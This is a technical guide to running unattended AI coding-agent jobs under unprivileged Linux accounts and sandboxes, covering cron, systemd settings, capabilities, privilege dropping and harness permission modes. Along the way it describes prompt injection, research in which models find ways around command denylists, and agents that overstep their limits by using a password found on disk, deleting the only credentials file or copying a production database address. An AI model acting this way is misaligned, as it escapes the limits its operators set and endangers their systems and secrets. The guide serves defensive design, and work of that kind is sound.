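# Running background AI agent jobs in sandboxes without root privileges

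## Background jobs, root and what a sandbox has to stop

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model produces a command, a program runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which produces the next command. Many people use agents at a keyboard and approve commands as they come. In a background job, a timer or an event starts the agent and nobody watches it work, so any limits have to be in place before it starts. The operator, who sets up the job, has two main ways to limit it. The job can run under a user account without administrative powers, and it can run inside a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network destinations, computing resources and operating-system services that a program can reach.

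Suppose a small software team uses an agent to update its project's dependencies, the outside code libraries the project relies on. At 02:00 each night, the agent clones the team's repository (copies the project's code and history from a hosting server), updates the dependencies and runs the tests. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it joins the project. The job has 45 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The job is risky because it downloads and runs strangers' code, and it holds a credential that lets it write to the team's repository.

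### From the model's text to the kernel

"On its own, a model can only propose shell commands," OpenAI writes. A separate program, called the harness, turns the model's output into commands, file edits and network requests, and carries them out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's Codex CLI, a harness that works on the user's own machine.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop. The harness waits for an event, such as a chat message or a scheduled trigger. It then assembles a prompt from standing instructions, stored memory, tool descriptions and the request, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness parses and executes it, appends the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete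 or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps.

Suppose the nightly job has reached the tests. With Anthropic's *bash tool*, which gives a model access to a command line, the model replies with a structured block containing the tool's name and, as text, the command that starts the test suite. The application runs that command in its own shell session and sends back the output. Anthropic explains that the model receives only the tool's description and the result, never the code that runs the command. So the model may not know which user account its command ran under.

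To run the command, the harness has to start a new process, which is a running program. On Linux, the harness first duplicates itself. The copy (the child) is nearly identical to the original (the parent) but has its own memory and process number (*fork(2)*, Linux manual). The child then replaces the copied program with the one the command names, here the test runner.

To read a file, the test runner has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, because only the kernel controls the disk, the memory and the network card. This request is called a system call, which *syscalls(2)* describes as the "fundamental interface" between an application and the kernel. The kernel checks which user the process belongs to and what the file's permissions allow, then either opens the file or returns an error. Everything an agent's commands do to the machine's files or network goes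 through system calls, so the kernel is a good place to set limits that hold whatever text the model produces.

### Whose permissions the child has

Each process carries a user number and one or more group numbers, which the kernel uses to identify who is making a request. According to *credentials(7)*, a child process receives copies of its parent's numbers, and it normally keeps them when it switches to a new program. The harness therefore runs with the identity of the account that started it, and so do the shell it opens, the test runner the shell starts, and any script that a newly downloaded package launches during the tests. The numbers are the same whether a model chose a command or the operator typed it.

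A child process inherits its parent's open files as well as its user numbers. The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, so the child can use a file that is already open even if it could not have opened it itself. The child usually inherits environment variables too (named settings that a program passes to its children), and operators often keep passwords and service keys there. An ordinary parent can also end up with a more powerful child unless the operator blocks set-user-ID, a mark on some programs that makes them run with the authority of the file's owner instead of the caller's. The `sudo` command, which lets approved users act as the administrator, works this way.

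The administrator's account on Unix systems is root, user number 0. *capabilities(7)* explains that traditional Unix kernels skip all permission checks for processes whose effective user number is 0 and apply them in full to all other processes. Administrators need root to install system software and manage accounts, but the nightly job does neither. An agent running as root can delete the operating system by mistake, but if it runs as an ordinary user, the kernel blocks deletions wherever that user lacks write permission.

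An operator can easily give an agent root by accident when scheduling it with cron, the usual timer on Linux. Cron is a daemon, a program that runs in the background with no user at a terminal. Every minute it checks its tables of jobs and starts whatever is due, as *cron(8)* describes. A job in a user's own table runs as that user. The system-wide tables have an extra field for the account name, and the sample line in *crontab(5)* has `root` in that field. An operator who copies the sample and changes only the time and the command therefore runs the harness as root, and every dependency's test scripts inherit root from the harness. The remedy is to name a different account, ideally one that exists only for this job.

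### Least privilege

The reasoning behind a separate account comes from the principle of least privilege, one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error, but also that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

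Under this principle, the agent running the nightly job should be able to read one repository, write in one directory (its workspace), download packages, run the tests and open one pull request. It does not need the developer's email, the company's other repositories or root.

Agents make the principle harder to apply. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare its permissions once, at installation. An agent has only a task described in ordinary language, and that task can change. In their example, a user tells an agent to post a comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent needs only write access to one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. A person or a program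 has to work out the new permissions when the agent's context already contains text from untrusted sources.

This objection is weaker for a background job. The nightly task doesn't change, so the operator can write the list once and test it. But nobody can foresee which commands the agent will try when an update breaks a test, so a list of files and destinations works much better than a list of approved commands.

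### Three sources of harm

Prompt injection is the danger researchers have studied most. An attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. In the nightly job, the instructions could be in a package's release notes or in an error message that a test prints. The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used general-purpose agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted data in a single context.

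Agents are useful partly because they can change what they do in response to outside text, so this ability can't simply be trained or filtered away. A tool's documentation, for example, is outside text that changes what an agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that reads one issue, finds that it depends on another, and sensibly changes its plan to summarise both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, but current agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from.

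An agent can cause damage by mistake, with no attacker involved. For example, it might try to clear out old build files but run the command in the wrong directory and delete something else, as people sometimes do.

The remaining source of harm is an agent that oversteps its limits to complete its task. Suppose the tests fail because one package is on a private server that requires a password. The agent searches the disk, finds a password in another project's configuration file, and uses it. It does this deliberately, without any planted instruction, because it helps get the tests passing, but the team never authorised it. In 2026 several agents went much further during security tests and entered the systems of real companies.

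A sandbox treats all three alike because the cause isn't visible in the request. Suppose a process tries to open the developer's private login key. The request contains the same path and comes from the same user ID whether the model read a malicious release note, confused two directories or looked for a way past an obstacle. If the sandbox makes that file inaccessible, the request fails in each case, and the operator doesn't need to work out the cause. Defences that work on the model have to address each cause separately.

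A rule written in the prompt, such as an order never to write outside the workspace, gives weaker protection than an enforced barrier. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from mistake prevention, and argued that a mechanism for preventing mistakes has little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass it. Prompt rules are only mistake prevention. Pirch and colleagues note that such guidance takes effect only through the model, so later text in the context can override it. These rules probably do prevent many mistakes, and they are easy to write. But a barrier that withstands deliberate attempts to bypass it also stops accidents.

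Because the sandbox applies the same limits whatever the motive, it cannot distinguish good uses of a permitted action from bad ones. The nightly job is allowed to open pull requests, so it could open one with a security hole, which the reviewer would have to catch.

### When nobody is watching

An interactive harness can ask for approval before it runs a risky command, but at 02:00 nobody is there to answer. Either the job waits for an answer until the 45 minutes run out, or the operator has in effect approved every command in advance.

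Another model could take the absent person's place and judge each command. But Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a language model's behaviour is probabilistic, so a guard that correctly denies access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Their figure is illustrative, not measured, but it shows how the risk grows with repeated attempts. If the guard faces one hostile attempt each night and fails independently 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in *n* nights is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 26% after 30 nights, 50% after 69 and about 97% after a year. Most jobs will not meet an attack every night, so the real risk may be far lower. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again.

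Repetition also matters for ordinary faults. If an agent deletes the wrong directory, a timer will still run the same command the next day, whereas a person who saw the deletion would not.

Operators also tend to discover problems late. Cron mails a job's output to the owner of the job table or to another address the operator chooses, or it can send the output to the system log instead. An empty address in the table turns the mail off. The mail contains only what the programs printed, and a script that copies a key to a server abroad doesn't need to print anything. If that happens at 02:10 and the developer starts work at 09:00, the key has been exposed for almost seven hours before anyone could notice. If nobody reads the mailbox, it could be weeks.

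### Authority and reach

People who call a job "unprivileged" often conflate whose authority the process has with what it can reach. Moving the nightly job from root to an ordinary account changes its authority, because the kernel now checks its requests. It does little to limit the job's reach, because an ordinary user on a typical Linux machine can still read much of the disk and connect to any address on the internet. A sandbox that exposes only the workspace and blocks the network limits reach, and can do so without changing the user ID. Containers and virtual machines also mostly limit reach. A root process in a narrow sandbox can reach very little, but it has full control over what it can reach and more ways to attack the sandbox than an ordinary process has.

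The kernel doesn't control everything a job is allowed to do. For example, the hosting service's server checks the credential for opening pull requests. The kernel on the team's machine treats a request that uses this credential as ordinary outgoing data, whether it opens a pull request or deletes a branch. Running the job without root therefore doesn't limit what the credential allows.

An agent without root can still do serious damage. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use, and an ordinary account is enough to commit all three.

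An agent can leak data if it can read a file and connect to the network. Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven real attacks, including a leak of secrets from Devin, a coding agent. They class that leak as a failure of least privilege and of control over where information flows. Agents tend to have access to a lot of sensitive data. Pirch and colleagues say that to work, OpenClaw-style agents need things such as keys for the model service, logins for the user's other accounts, and local files. Their study leaves out coding agents because, they argue, those run in more tightly controlled environments. That may be true of a coding assistant that a company hosts, but a harness that cron starts on a team's own server has only the controls that the team has put there.

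A job running in an ordinary account can modify source code, or push to the repository and overwrite a colleague's work. It can also schedule further processes for later nights unless the operator prevents it, because every user can define a table of cron jobs (*crontab(5)*).

Denial of use is the easiest harm for an agent to cause. The agent can delete the account's files, fill the disk, or start so many processes that the account reaches its process limit. Linux counts that limit per user, so the owner's other programs then can't start new processes either.

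On a developer's machine, most of what needs protecting belongs to the developer's account, not root. Reinstalling an operating system takes an afternoon, but an attacker may use a stolen key to get into other systems before anyone revokes it. Running the nightly job under a separate account with an empty home directory removes its access to most of the developer's files and keys. The job must still have the credential for the pull request, because it can't finish without it.

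## Listing what the job needs before it runs unattended

Before the first run, the team should write a specification for the nightly job and block everything that isn't in it. The specification should cover files read, files written, network destinations, credentials, tools, time, memory and spending. To fill it in, the team goes through each step of the run (clone, update, test, open the pull request) and lists only what the step would fail without. A supervised trial run will probably turn up a few more needs, such as a package that fetches a second file from another server while it installs.

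The harness itself also needs file and network access. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, needs write access to the project directory, the harness's own settings paths and a temporary directory, plus a connection to the model service. Signing in to an account requires access to two more addresses, but a job that uses an API key (a secret string that identifies the customer) doesn't need them. Anthropic also warns that a session able to rewrite its own configuration could add commands that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. So the job should be able to write the harness's logs but not its configuration.

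| Item | What the job gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | A fresh clone of one repository, the programming language's software, system libraries, the harness's settings | The tests can't start without them |
| Files written | The workspace, a temporary directory and the harness's logs, but no configuration files | Updates change the dependency files, and tests leave output behind |
| Network destinations | The code-hosting server, one package registry, the model service | Cloning and the pull request, downloads, and model calls |
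| Credentials | A token for one repository, with the main branch protected on the server, and a key for the model service | The job has to push a new branch, open a pull request and call the model |
| Tools | Shell, file editor, git, package manager, test runner | These cover all four steps, so the job needs no extra tool servers |
| Time | 45 minutes | Leaves room for a slow test run and ends a stuck one before morning |
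| Memory | 4 GB | The tests fit, and a runaway process can't starve the server's other programs |
| Spending | $5 a night on model calls | Holds a loop of failed repairs to about $150 a month |

The spending figure is only an example, and a few trial runs would give a better one.

It helps to write the refusals down as well, so that whoever maintains the job later knows the omissions were deliberate. The nightly job doesn't get:

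- other repositories, anyone's home directory, or files that belong to other jobs
- changes to git hooks (scripts that git runs automatically), harness settings or the files that define automated builds, even inside the workspace
- any other network address, including machines on the office network
- pushes to the main branch, rewritten branch history, or approval of its own pull request
- `sudo`, new cron jobs, or processes that outlive the run
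- extra time, memory or money partway through a run.

The dependency file doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The job requires the agent to edit it, but in some package systems the same file can also define commands that run during installation or testing. The reviewer should therefore check that the pull request changes only version numbers.

The agent may not need the repository token. In a sample workflow in OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, Codex edits the files, and a separate step opens the pull request after Codex finishes. A job that works this way can leave the token off the list of what the agent needs.

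### Permission prompts with nobody to answer them

When an action needs approval and nobody is there to give it, the harness can wait until the time runs out, refuse the action, or allow it. Allowing every such action lets the agent use everything its account and sandbox can reach. Refusal is the safest default, but it only works if the operator has already approved what the job needs. Otherwise the agent can't even run the tests.

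The table compares four harnesses, based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's for Codex, Google's *Policy engine* for Gemini CLI, and OpenClaw's documentation.

| Harness | Default in an unattended run | How the operator grants more | Setting that allows nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (`claude -p`) | Refuses actions that need approval | Rules for named actions, or auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions | `bypassPermissions` |
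| Codex (`codex exec`) | Runs in a read-only sandbox | The `workspace-write` sandbox | `danger-full-access` |
| Gemini CLI | Refuses actions that need approval | Policy rules | `yolo` mode |
| OpenClaw | Refuses if it can't reach anyone to ask | `askFallback` set to `allowlist` | `askFallback` set to `full` |

All four defaults are cautious, but defaults change between versions. Before version 2.1.302, some unattended Claude Code runs could start in auto mode. Earlier versions of Gemini CLI had a related fault, according to a Google advisory republished by the security firm Miggo. When they ran unattended, they automatically trusted their working folder and loaded configuration from it, which is risky when a stranger wrote the files. Google has since tightened this behaviour. The team should therefore set the permission mode explicitly and test it again after each upgrade.

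Permissive settings are tempting because they stop the errors. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a review of 290 public misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approvals. The owner of a background job can avoid that choice by approving the job's known needs once. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start as root in its most permissive setting, `bypassPermissions`, unless it detects that it is already inside a sandbox.

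A refusal doesn't necessarily end the run. In Claude Code's auto mode, an interactive session goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. An unattended run normally has nobody to ask, so Claude Code refuses the action and the agent carries on. The agent may find a legitimate alternative, or it may spend the rest of the run trying to get around the block, and each attempt gives the reviewing model another chance to make a mistake. For a job this predictable, it would be better to stop after a few refusals and report them.

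Auto mode also allows more than the nightly specification does. It lets the agent push to any ordinary branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one. In unattended runs, it also lets the agent read files outside the working directory by default. The nightly job needs neither permission, though both may be reasonable defaults for a developer at a keyboard.

Anthropic's hosted scheduled tasks don't offer a choice of permission mode. According to Anthropic, what a task can reach depends on the repositories, network access and connectors (links to services such as Slack) that the user selects. A new task includes all of the user's connectors unless the user removes them, and the agent can write through them as well as read, so a job that updates dependencies could also be able to post in the company's chat. Anthropic also notes that "succeeded" means only that a run ended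 without a reported failure. The agent may have hit a blocked address and never finished the update, so the team needs to check that the pull request exists.

### Filtering commands by name

Many operators try to turn a specification into a denylist, a list of commands the harness must refuse. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode.

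Chen and Lin's tool, ShellSieve, first infers which operations a blocklist's author meant to block, such as reading a certain kind of file. A language model then goes through the other commands on a standard Linux system and proposes ones that could do the same thing. ShellSieve runs each proposal in a sandbox and checks for the effect, so every bypass it reports has worked at least once. Chen and Lin call a blocklist fragile for an operation if it blocks one way of performing it but misses another.

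The ShellSieve study tested seven file operations, including reading, writing, copying and deleting, but no network operations. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it were fragile. The real figures could be higher, since ShellSieve only finds bypasses that the model generates.

Adding the missing commands is rarely practical. An author would have to add 217 commands on average to block file reading completely, but only three to block changes to file permissions. Authors were more likely to miss obscure commands and commands that do several jobs. Chen and Lin suggest that authors deliberately leave the versatile commands off the list because they need them for ordinary work.

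The definition of fragility is strict. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who can steer the agent and has read the list, so one gap is enough to defeat it. That assumption is realistic when the list is in a public repository. But someone who bans the usual delete command may only want to catch a common mistake, and the list can do that well even if it leaves other ways to delete a file.

A list of permitted commands is stricter, but a permitted command can still run harmful code. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026 by NVIDIA's AI Red Team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), points out that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control what it does next. The nightly job has to permit the test runner, which executes whatever code the new packages contain. The tools row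 in the specification is therefore useful for planning, but for protection, the operating system has to enforce limits on files and destinations for every process.

### Telling the agent its scope

The operator can also put the specification in the prompt. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents exceed a harmless request when no attacker is involved. They counted a run as overeager if the agent took an unauthorised action that changed the system or read a sensitive file. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, one of which is the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents tested deleted that file.

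A test of the effect of wording used 76 scenarios, each written in two versions that differed only in a passage stating what the user had agreed to. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios with that passage and 17.1% without it. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the passage and 15.8% without it.

The effect is probably smaller in general. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. They also built a larger benchmark of 500 scenarios and ran it about 7,500 times across four products and six models, varying the statement of scope along with four other features. In that benchmark, the difference for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The automatic scoring was also somewhat too strict. In a sample of 50 runs, human reviewers agreed with 19 of the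 25 problems it reported.

The choice of harness made a much bigger difference. On the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that stops to ask before continuing. Across the three models that all four harnesses ran, OpenHands still completed 74.8% of its tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, so its caution doesn't seem to have reduced completion much. However, the harnesses ran with their permission gates disabled, so the rates apply more to a job in `bypassPermissions` than to one that refuses unlisted actions.

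A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), includes a case that resembles the nightly job. The prompt gave no permission to use production credentials. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 read the database files it needed, then opened a settings file outside its scope and copied the production database's address into the script it was writing. If the nightly agent did the same, the address would end up in a pull request.

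The nightly prompt should name the repository and the files the agent may change, and tell the agent to stop and report if something blocks it. This takes only a few lines, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. Anthropic warns that auto mode's reviewing model can miss a limit the user stated in conversation if the harness later condenses the history and drops that message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that blocks the action.

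### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's team considers three controls mandatory against prompt injection:

- **Network:** block connections except to known-good destinations, so that the agent can't send data out or give an attacker remote access.
- **Writes outside the workspace:** block them, because some files there, such as shell start-up scripts, run automatically later and outside the sandbox.
- **Configuration files:** block changes to them everywhere, including inside the workspace, because hooks and the start-up commands of MCP servers (programs that offer an agent extra tools) often run unsandboxed.

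The nightly specification already includes all three. NVIDIA recommends six more:

- Block reads outside the workspace.
- Sandbox the whole development environment and everything it starts, under a separate user where possible.
- Use a virtual machine, so that the sandbox doesn't share the host's kernel.
- Ask the user each time an action would break the isolation rules, instead of remembering an earlier approval.
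- Supply secrets in a way that keeps them from the agent.
- Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly, so that code and secrets don't build up in it.

Limits on what the agent can read should be mandatory for the nightly job. Blocking unknown destinations makes a stolen secret harder to send out, but the job can still send data to the destinations it is allowed to reach. An agent that can read a colleague's key could paste it into the pull request, and whatever the agent reads also goes to the model provider.

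NVIDIA suggests allowing free access within the workspace except for configuration files, permitting a short list of specific exceptions, and refusing everything else unless a person approves it case by case. It also recommends company-wide prohibitions that no individual approval can override. Nobody is available to approve requests when the nightly job runs at 02:00, so the sandbox has to refuse anything that would need approval. If an update needs a new download server, that night's run fails, and the team decides in the morning whether to add the server to the list.

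## Running the job without root

Under the team's specification, the nightly job has no `sudo` or other administrative powers, so the harness must start under an ordinary account, and nothing it starts may be able to gain root. Cron and systemd (the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems) can handle much of this but not all of it, and a hand-written launch script can easily get it wrong.

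### Real, effective and saved user IDs

Linux gives every process a real, an effective, and a saved user ID. The real user ID identifies the process's owner, the kernel uses the effective user ID for most permission checks, and the saved user ID lets the process return to an earlier identity. Each process also has the same three kinds of group ID, plus a list of supplementary groups, each of which can give it access to more files. Linux also keeps a filesystem user ID for file checks, but most programs can ignore it because, according to *credentials(7)*, it changes along with the effective ID.

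The extra user IDs exist mainly for set-user-ID programs. Suppose an account with user ID 1500 starts a set-user-ID program that root owns. The real ID stays at 1500, while the effective and saved IDs become 0. The program can set its effective ID to 1500 while it works on the user's files and then go back to 0, because its saved ID is still 0. To give up root permanently, it has to make sure none of the three IDs is 0.

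A process with an effective user ID of 1500 may be able to become root with one system call. If a root script changes only its effective ID before it starts the harness, the real ID is still 0, and every child process inherits it. A test script in a newly downloaded package could then regain root without exploiting a vulnerability.

### Giving up root in the right order

Cron's daemon runs as root and switches to the user's identity before it runs that user's job, as Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner (2008), in *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity*, point out. Systemd makes a similar switch. An operator who writes a launcher that starts as root has to do the same thing in this order:

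1. Replace the supplementary groups.
2. Set the real, effective and saved group IDs.
3. Set the real, effective and saved user IDs.
4. Read all the IDs back, then try to regain root and stop the job if that works.

A process has to change its groups before its user ID because only a process with root's user authority can choose its groups freely. Being in group 0 doesn't help. Linux divides root's authority into separate powers called capabilities, one of which allows a process to change its groups. The kernel disables that capability when the effective user ID changes from 0 to another number.

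*Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) traces both orders for a program that has root's user and group authority but was started by user 100 in group 200. The table lists the IDs as real / effective / saved.

| Stage | Group first (correct) | User first (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | user 100 / 0 / 0, group 200 / 0 / 0 | user 100 / 0 / 0, group 200 / 0 / 0 |
| After the first call | user 100 / 0 / 0, group 200 / 200 / 200 | user 100 / 100 / 100, group 200 / 0 / 0 |
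| After the second call | user 100 / 100 / 100, group 200 / 200 / 200 | user 100 / 100 / 100, group 200 / 200 / **0** |

If a process drops its privileges in the wrong order, its saved group ID is still 0, so it can return to root's group at any time. Linux overwrites the saved IDs with the effective ones when a process starts a new program, so this is mostly a risk for long-running programs such as mail servers.

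A launcher that switches users before groups can leave the nightly job with root's group access. The launcher starts with 0 as all three user IDs and all three group IDs. If it switches to user 1500 first, it can't then switch to group 1500, because an unprivileged process can only choose among the group IDs it already has. It stays in group 0 and keeps root's supplementary groups. If it ignores the error and carries on, the harness inherits all of these groups and their read and write access to files.

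Tsafrir and colleagues added supplementary groups, which Chen and colleagues had left out of their analysis. They change the supplementary list before the main group because FreeBSD stores the effective group as the first entry in that list, so changing the list later can also change the effective group. On Linux, the two steps work in either order, as long as both come before the change of user.

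Programs have gone wrong without the last step. According to the Linux man-pages' *setuid(2)*, the basic call for changing user can fail even for root, and not checking for that failure is a "grave security error". Before Linux 3.1, for example, the call failed if the target account had reached its process limit. If leftover processes had filled the job account's limit, a launcher that ignored the failure would have run the harness as root.

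Checking for an error isn't enough either, because `setuid` returns success whether it has changed all three IDs or only the effective one. Chen and colleagues describe a kernel bug that let a user start the mail server Sendmail without the capability to change IDs, so Sendmail's attempt to give up root left 0 in the saved ID. Tsafrir and colleagues looked for a new case and found one in the first program they examined, the mail server Exim. Its code was written as if `setuid` always changes all three IDs, which isn't true on Linux when the caller isn't root.

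Both papers recommend `setresuid`, which sets each of the three user IDs explicitly and changes either all of them or none. A shell script can instead use `setpriv`, a standard Linux tool, to change the user and groups and then start the job.

### Linux capabilities and the bounding set

Linux has about 40 capabilities, and a process can hold some of them without running as root. *capabilities(7)* lists what each one permits. `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` lets a process ignore file permissions, `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` lets it inspect other users' processes, and `CAP_SYS_MODULE` lets it load code into the kernel. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many operations, from mounting filesystems to administering device drivers, that the manual suggests calling it "the new root". A container or service that holds `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` is privileged in practice, even if it runs as an ordinary user.

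The nightly job needs no capabilities. The most likely reason to add one is a test that starts a web server on port 80, since ports below 1024 require `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE`. Changing the test to use port 8080 is simpler.

Starting without capabilities doesn't stop a process from gaining them later by running a set-user-ID program. The bounding set limits what it can gain. When an ordinary process runs a set-user-ID program that belongs to root and has no capabilities of its own attached, the kernel calculates the new set of permitted capabilities as

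permitted = inheritable ∪ bounding

where the inheritable set holds capabilities that a process can carry over into some programs it starts. If both sets are empty, the program gains nothing. A process can't put a capability back into its bounding set after removing it. Removing one also requires a capability, `CAP_SETPCAP`, so the launcher has to empty the set before it gives up root.

Even with an empty bounding set, the set-user-ID program runs with an effective user ID of 0, although it gets no capabilities. Root owns most of the system's configuration files, and a file's owner can usually write to it without any capabilities, so the program can usually change those files.

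### The no_new_privs flag

Once a process sets the `no_new_privs` flag, it can't gain privileges by starting a new program. The kernel ignores the program's set-user-ID and set-group-ID bits and any capabilities attached to its file. Children inherit the flag, and no process can clear it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*. Since `sudo` is a set-user-ID program, it stops working for the agent and everything the agent starts, even if the account has permission to use it.

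The flag only affects what happens when a process starts a program. A process that is already root can still change its user ID, so a launcher that sets the flag without also changing user gains very little protection. A process with the flag can also receive an open file from a more privileged process, or send requests to a service that runs as root.

The kernel documentation also warns that the flag may stop security modules such as AppArmor and SELinux from applying tighter rules when a particular program starts. If the server relies on those rules, the team should check that they still apply to the job.

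### The identity lines of the service file

Systemd reads a service's settings from a text file. For the nightly job, three lines cover most of the identity settings:

```
[Service]
User=deps-agent
NoNewPrivileges=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=
```

- `User=deps-agent` makes systemd switch to that account before it starts the harness. Without this line, a system service runs as root. If the account doesn't exist, the service fails to start, which is the right result. Systemd also gives the process every supplementary group that the account belongs to, so the account itself must not be in any powerful group.
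- `NoNewPrivileges=yes` sets the flag for the harness and all its children.
- `CapabilityBoundingSet=` with nothing after the equals sign empties the bounding set. Leaving the line out doesn't have this effect.

If the operator puts a plus sign in front of a command in the service file, systemd runs that command with full privileges, ignoring these settings. People use the plus sign for preparation steps, such as creating a directory. That's reasonable if the step runs a fixed command, but not if it runs a script from the repository.

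The operator can write `DynamicUser=yes` instead of the `User=` line. Systemd then picks an unused user ID when the service starts and releases it when the service stops. It also turns on `NoNewPrivileges=` and makes most of the filesystem read-only for the service. This suits a job that clones its repository afresh each night, because no permanent account builds up files, keys and group memberships. Anything that must last between runs, such as the harness's logs, needs a directory that systemd manages for the service (`StateDirectory=`). A fixed account is easier if people often inspect the job's files by hand.

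Cron gives the operator less control. Root's own crontab and an ordinary user's crontab have the same format, with no column for the account, so the same line can be harmless in one and dangerous in the other:

```
0 2 * * * /srv/deps-agent/run-job
```

`sudo crontab -e` edits root's crontab, so an agent scheduled there will run as root. `sudo crontab -u deps-agent -e` edits the job account's crontab instead.

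| | Root's crontab | The job account's crontab | The systemd service above |
|---|---|---|---|
| User the agent runs as | root | `deps-agent` | `deps-agent` |
| `sudo` | Unnecessary, since the agent is already root | Works if the account has permission | Doesn't work |
| Bounding set | Normally full | Normally full | Empty |
| Who can change the schedule | Root, and so the agent | Root and usually the job account | Root |

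A job in the account's own crontab can still get the flag if the operator puts `setpriv --no-new-privs` in front of the command, which doesn't require root. The job can't empty its capability bounding set that way, but that matters much less with the flag on. The systemd service is the better choice because its settings are in a file that the agent can't edit.

### Separating the privileged part

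Some programs can't give up all their privileges because one step needs them. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) addresses this problem in OpenSSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote Unix machine. The OpenSSH server needs root to check passwords and start users' sessions, but it also has to process data from strangers on the internet.

One design splits a login server into a small monitor process that stays root and an unprivileged child that handles the network. Before a user logs in, the child runs under otherwise unused user and group IDs and can access only an empty directory. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks whether the request is valid at that stage of the login and shuts down if it isn't. The child never receives the server's private key. It sends the monitor the data to be signed and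 gets the signature back.

After the split, about 68% of the code ran without privileges, counting the libraries OpenSSH uses. Provos and colleagues inferred that about two thirds of programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. That assumes errors are spread evenly through the code, which they may not be. Stronger evidence is that the design would have limited the damage from five serious flaws in OpenSSH and its libraries, some of which nobody had discovered when they built it. Logins were barely slower, taking 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

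The privileged step in the nightly job is opening the pull request, which requires the repository token but not root. OpenAI's sample workflow separates this step from the agent's work. The team could do the same by giving the token to a second account, `deps-publish`, which runs a short program after the agent finishes. The program copies the changed dependency files into its own clean clone, checks that they contain only version changes, pushes a new branch and opens the pull request.

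The link between the two parts is still open to attack. Provos and colleagues warn that someone who controls the child can send malformed requests to look for an error in the monitor. The publishing program should therefore treat everything in the workspace as untrusted, including file names and the agent's description of its changes. It shouldn't run git inside the agent's workspace either, because a git hook or setting that the agent left there could run commands under the account that holds the token.

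### Root inside a container

Many container images run their programs as root unless the operator chooses another user. Root in a container is a different user from root on the host only if the container has its own user namespace. Docker's traditional default setup doesn't create one, so user 0 in the container is also user 0 on the host. Docker removes some capabilities and hides most of the host's files. But if the operator shares a host directory with the container, the agent can write there as root, and if it escapes from the container, it is root on the host.

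A user namespace gives a group of processes its own numbering of users. The kernel translates the numbers with a map, and each line of the map has three fields: the first user ID inside, the first user ID outside, and the number of IDs in the range. For example:

```
0 100000 65536
```

This line maps inside user *u* to outside user 100000 + *u*, for every *u* from 0 to 65535.

| User ID inside | User ID on the host |
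|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 100000 |
| 1000 | 101000 |
| 65535 | 165535 |
| 70000 | None |

Suppose the agent is root in this container and creates a file in a shared directory. On the host, the file belongs to user 100000, who has no special rights. If the agent tries to open a host file that only root can read, the kernel translates the agent's ID to 100000 before checking permissions, so the attempt fails.

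Root inside the namespace starts with every capability, but these capabilities apply only to resources the namespace controls. According to the Linux man page *user_namespaces(7)*, this root user can mount certain kinds of filesystem and create further namespaces, but it can't set the system clock, load a kernel module, create a device or mount an ordinary disk.

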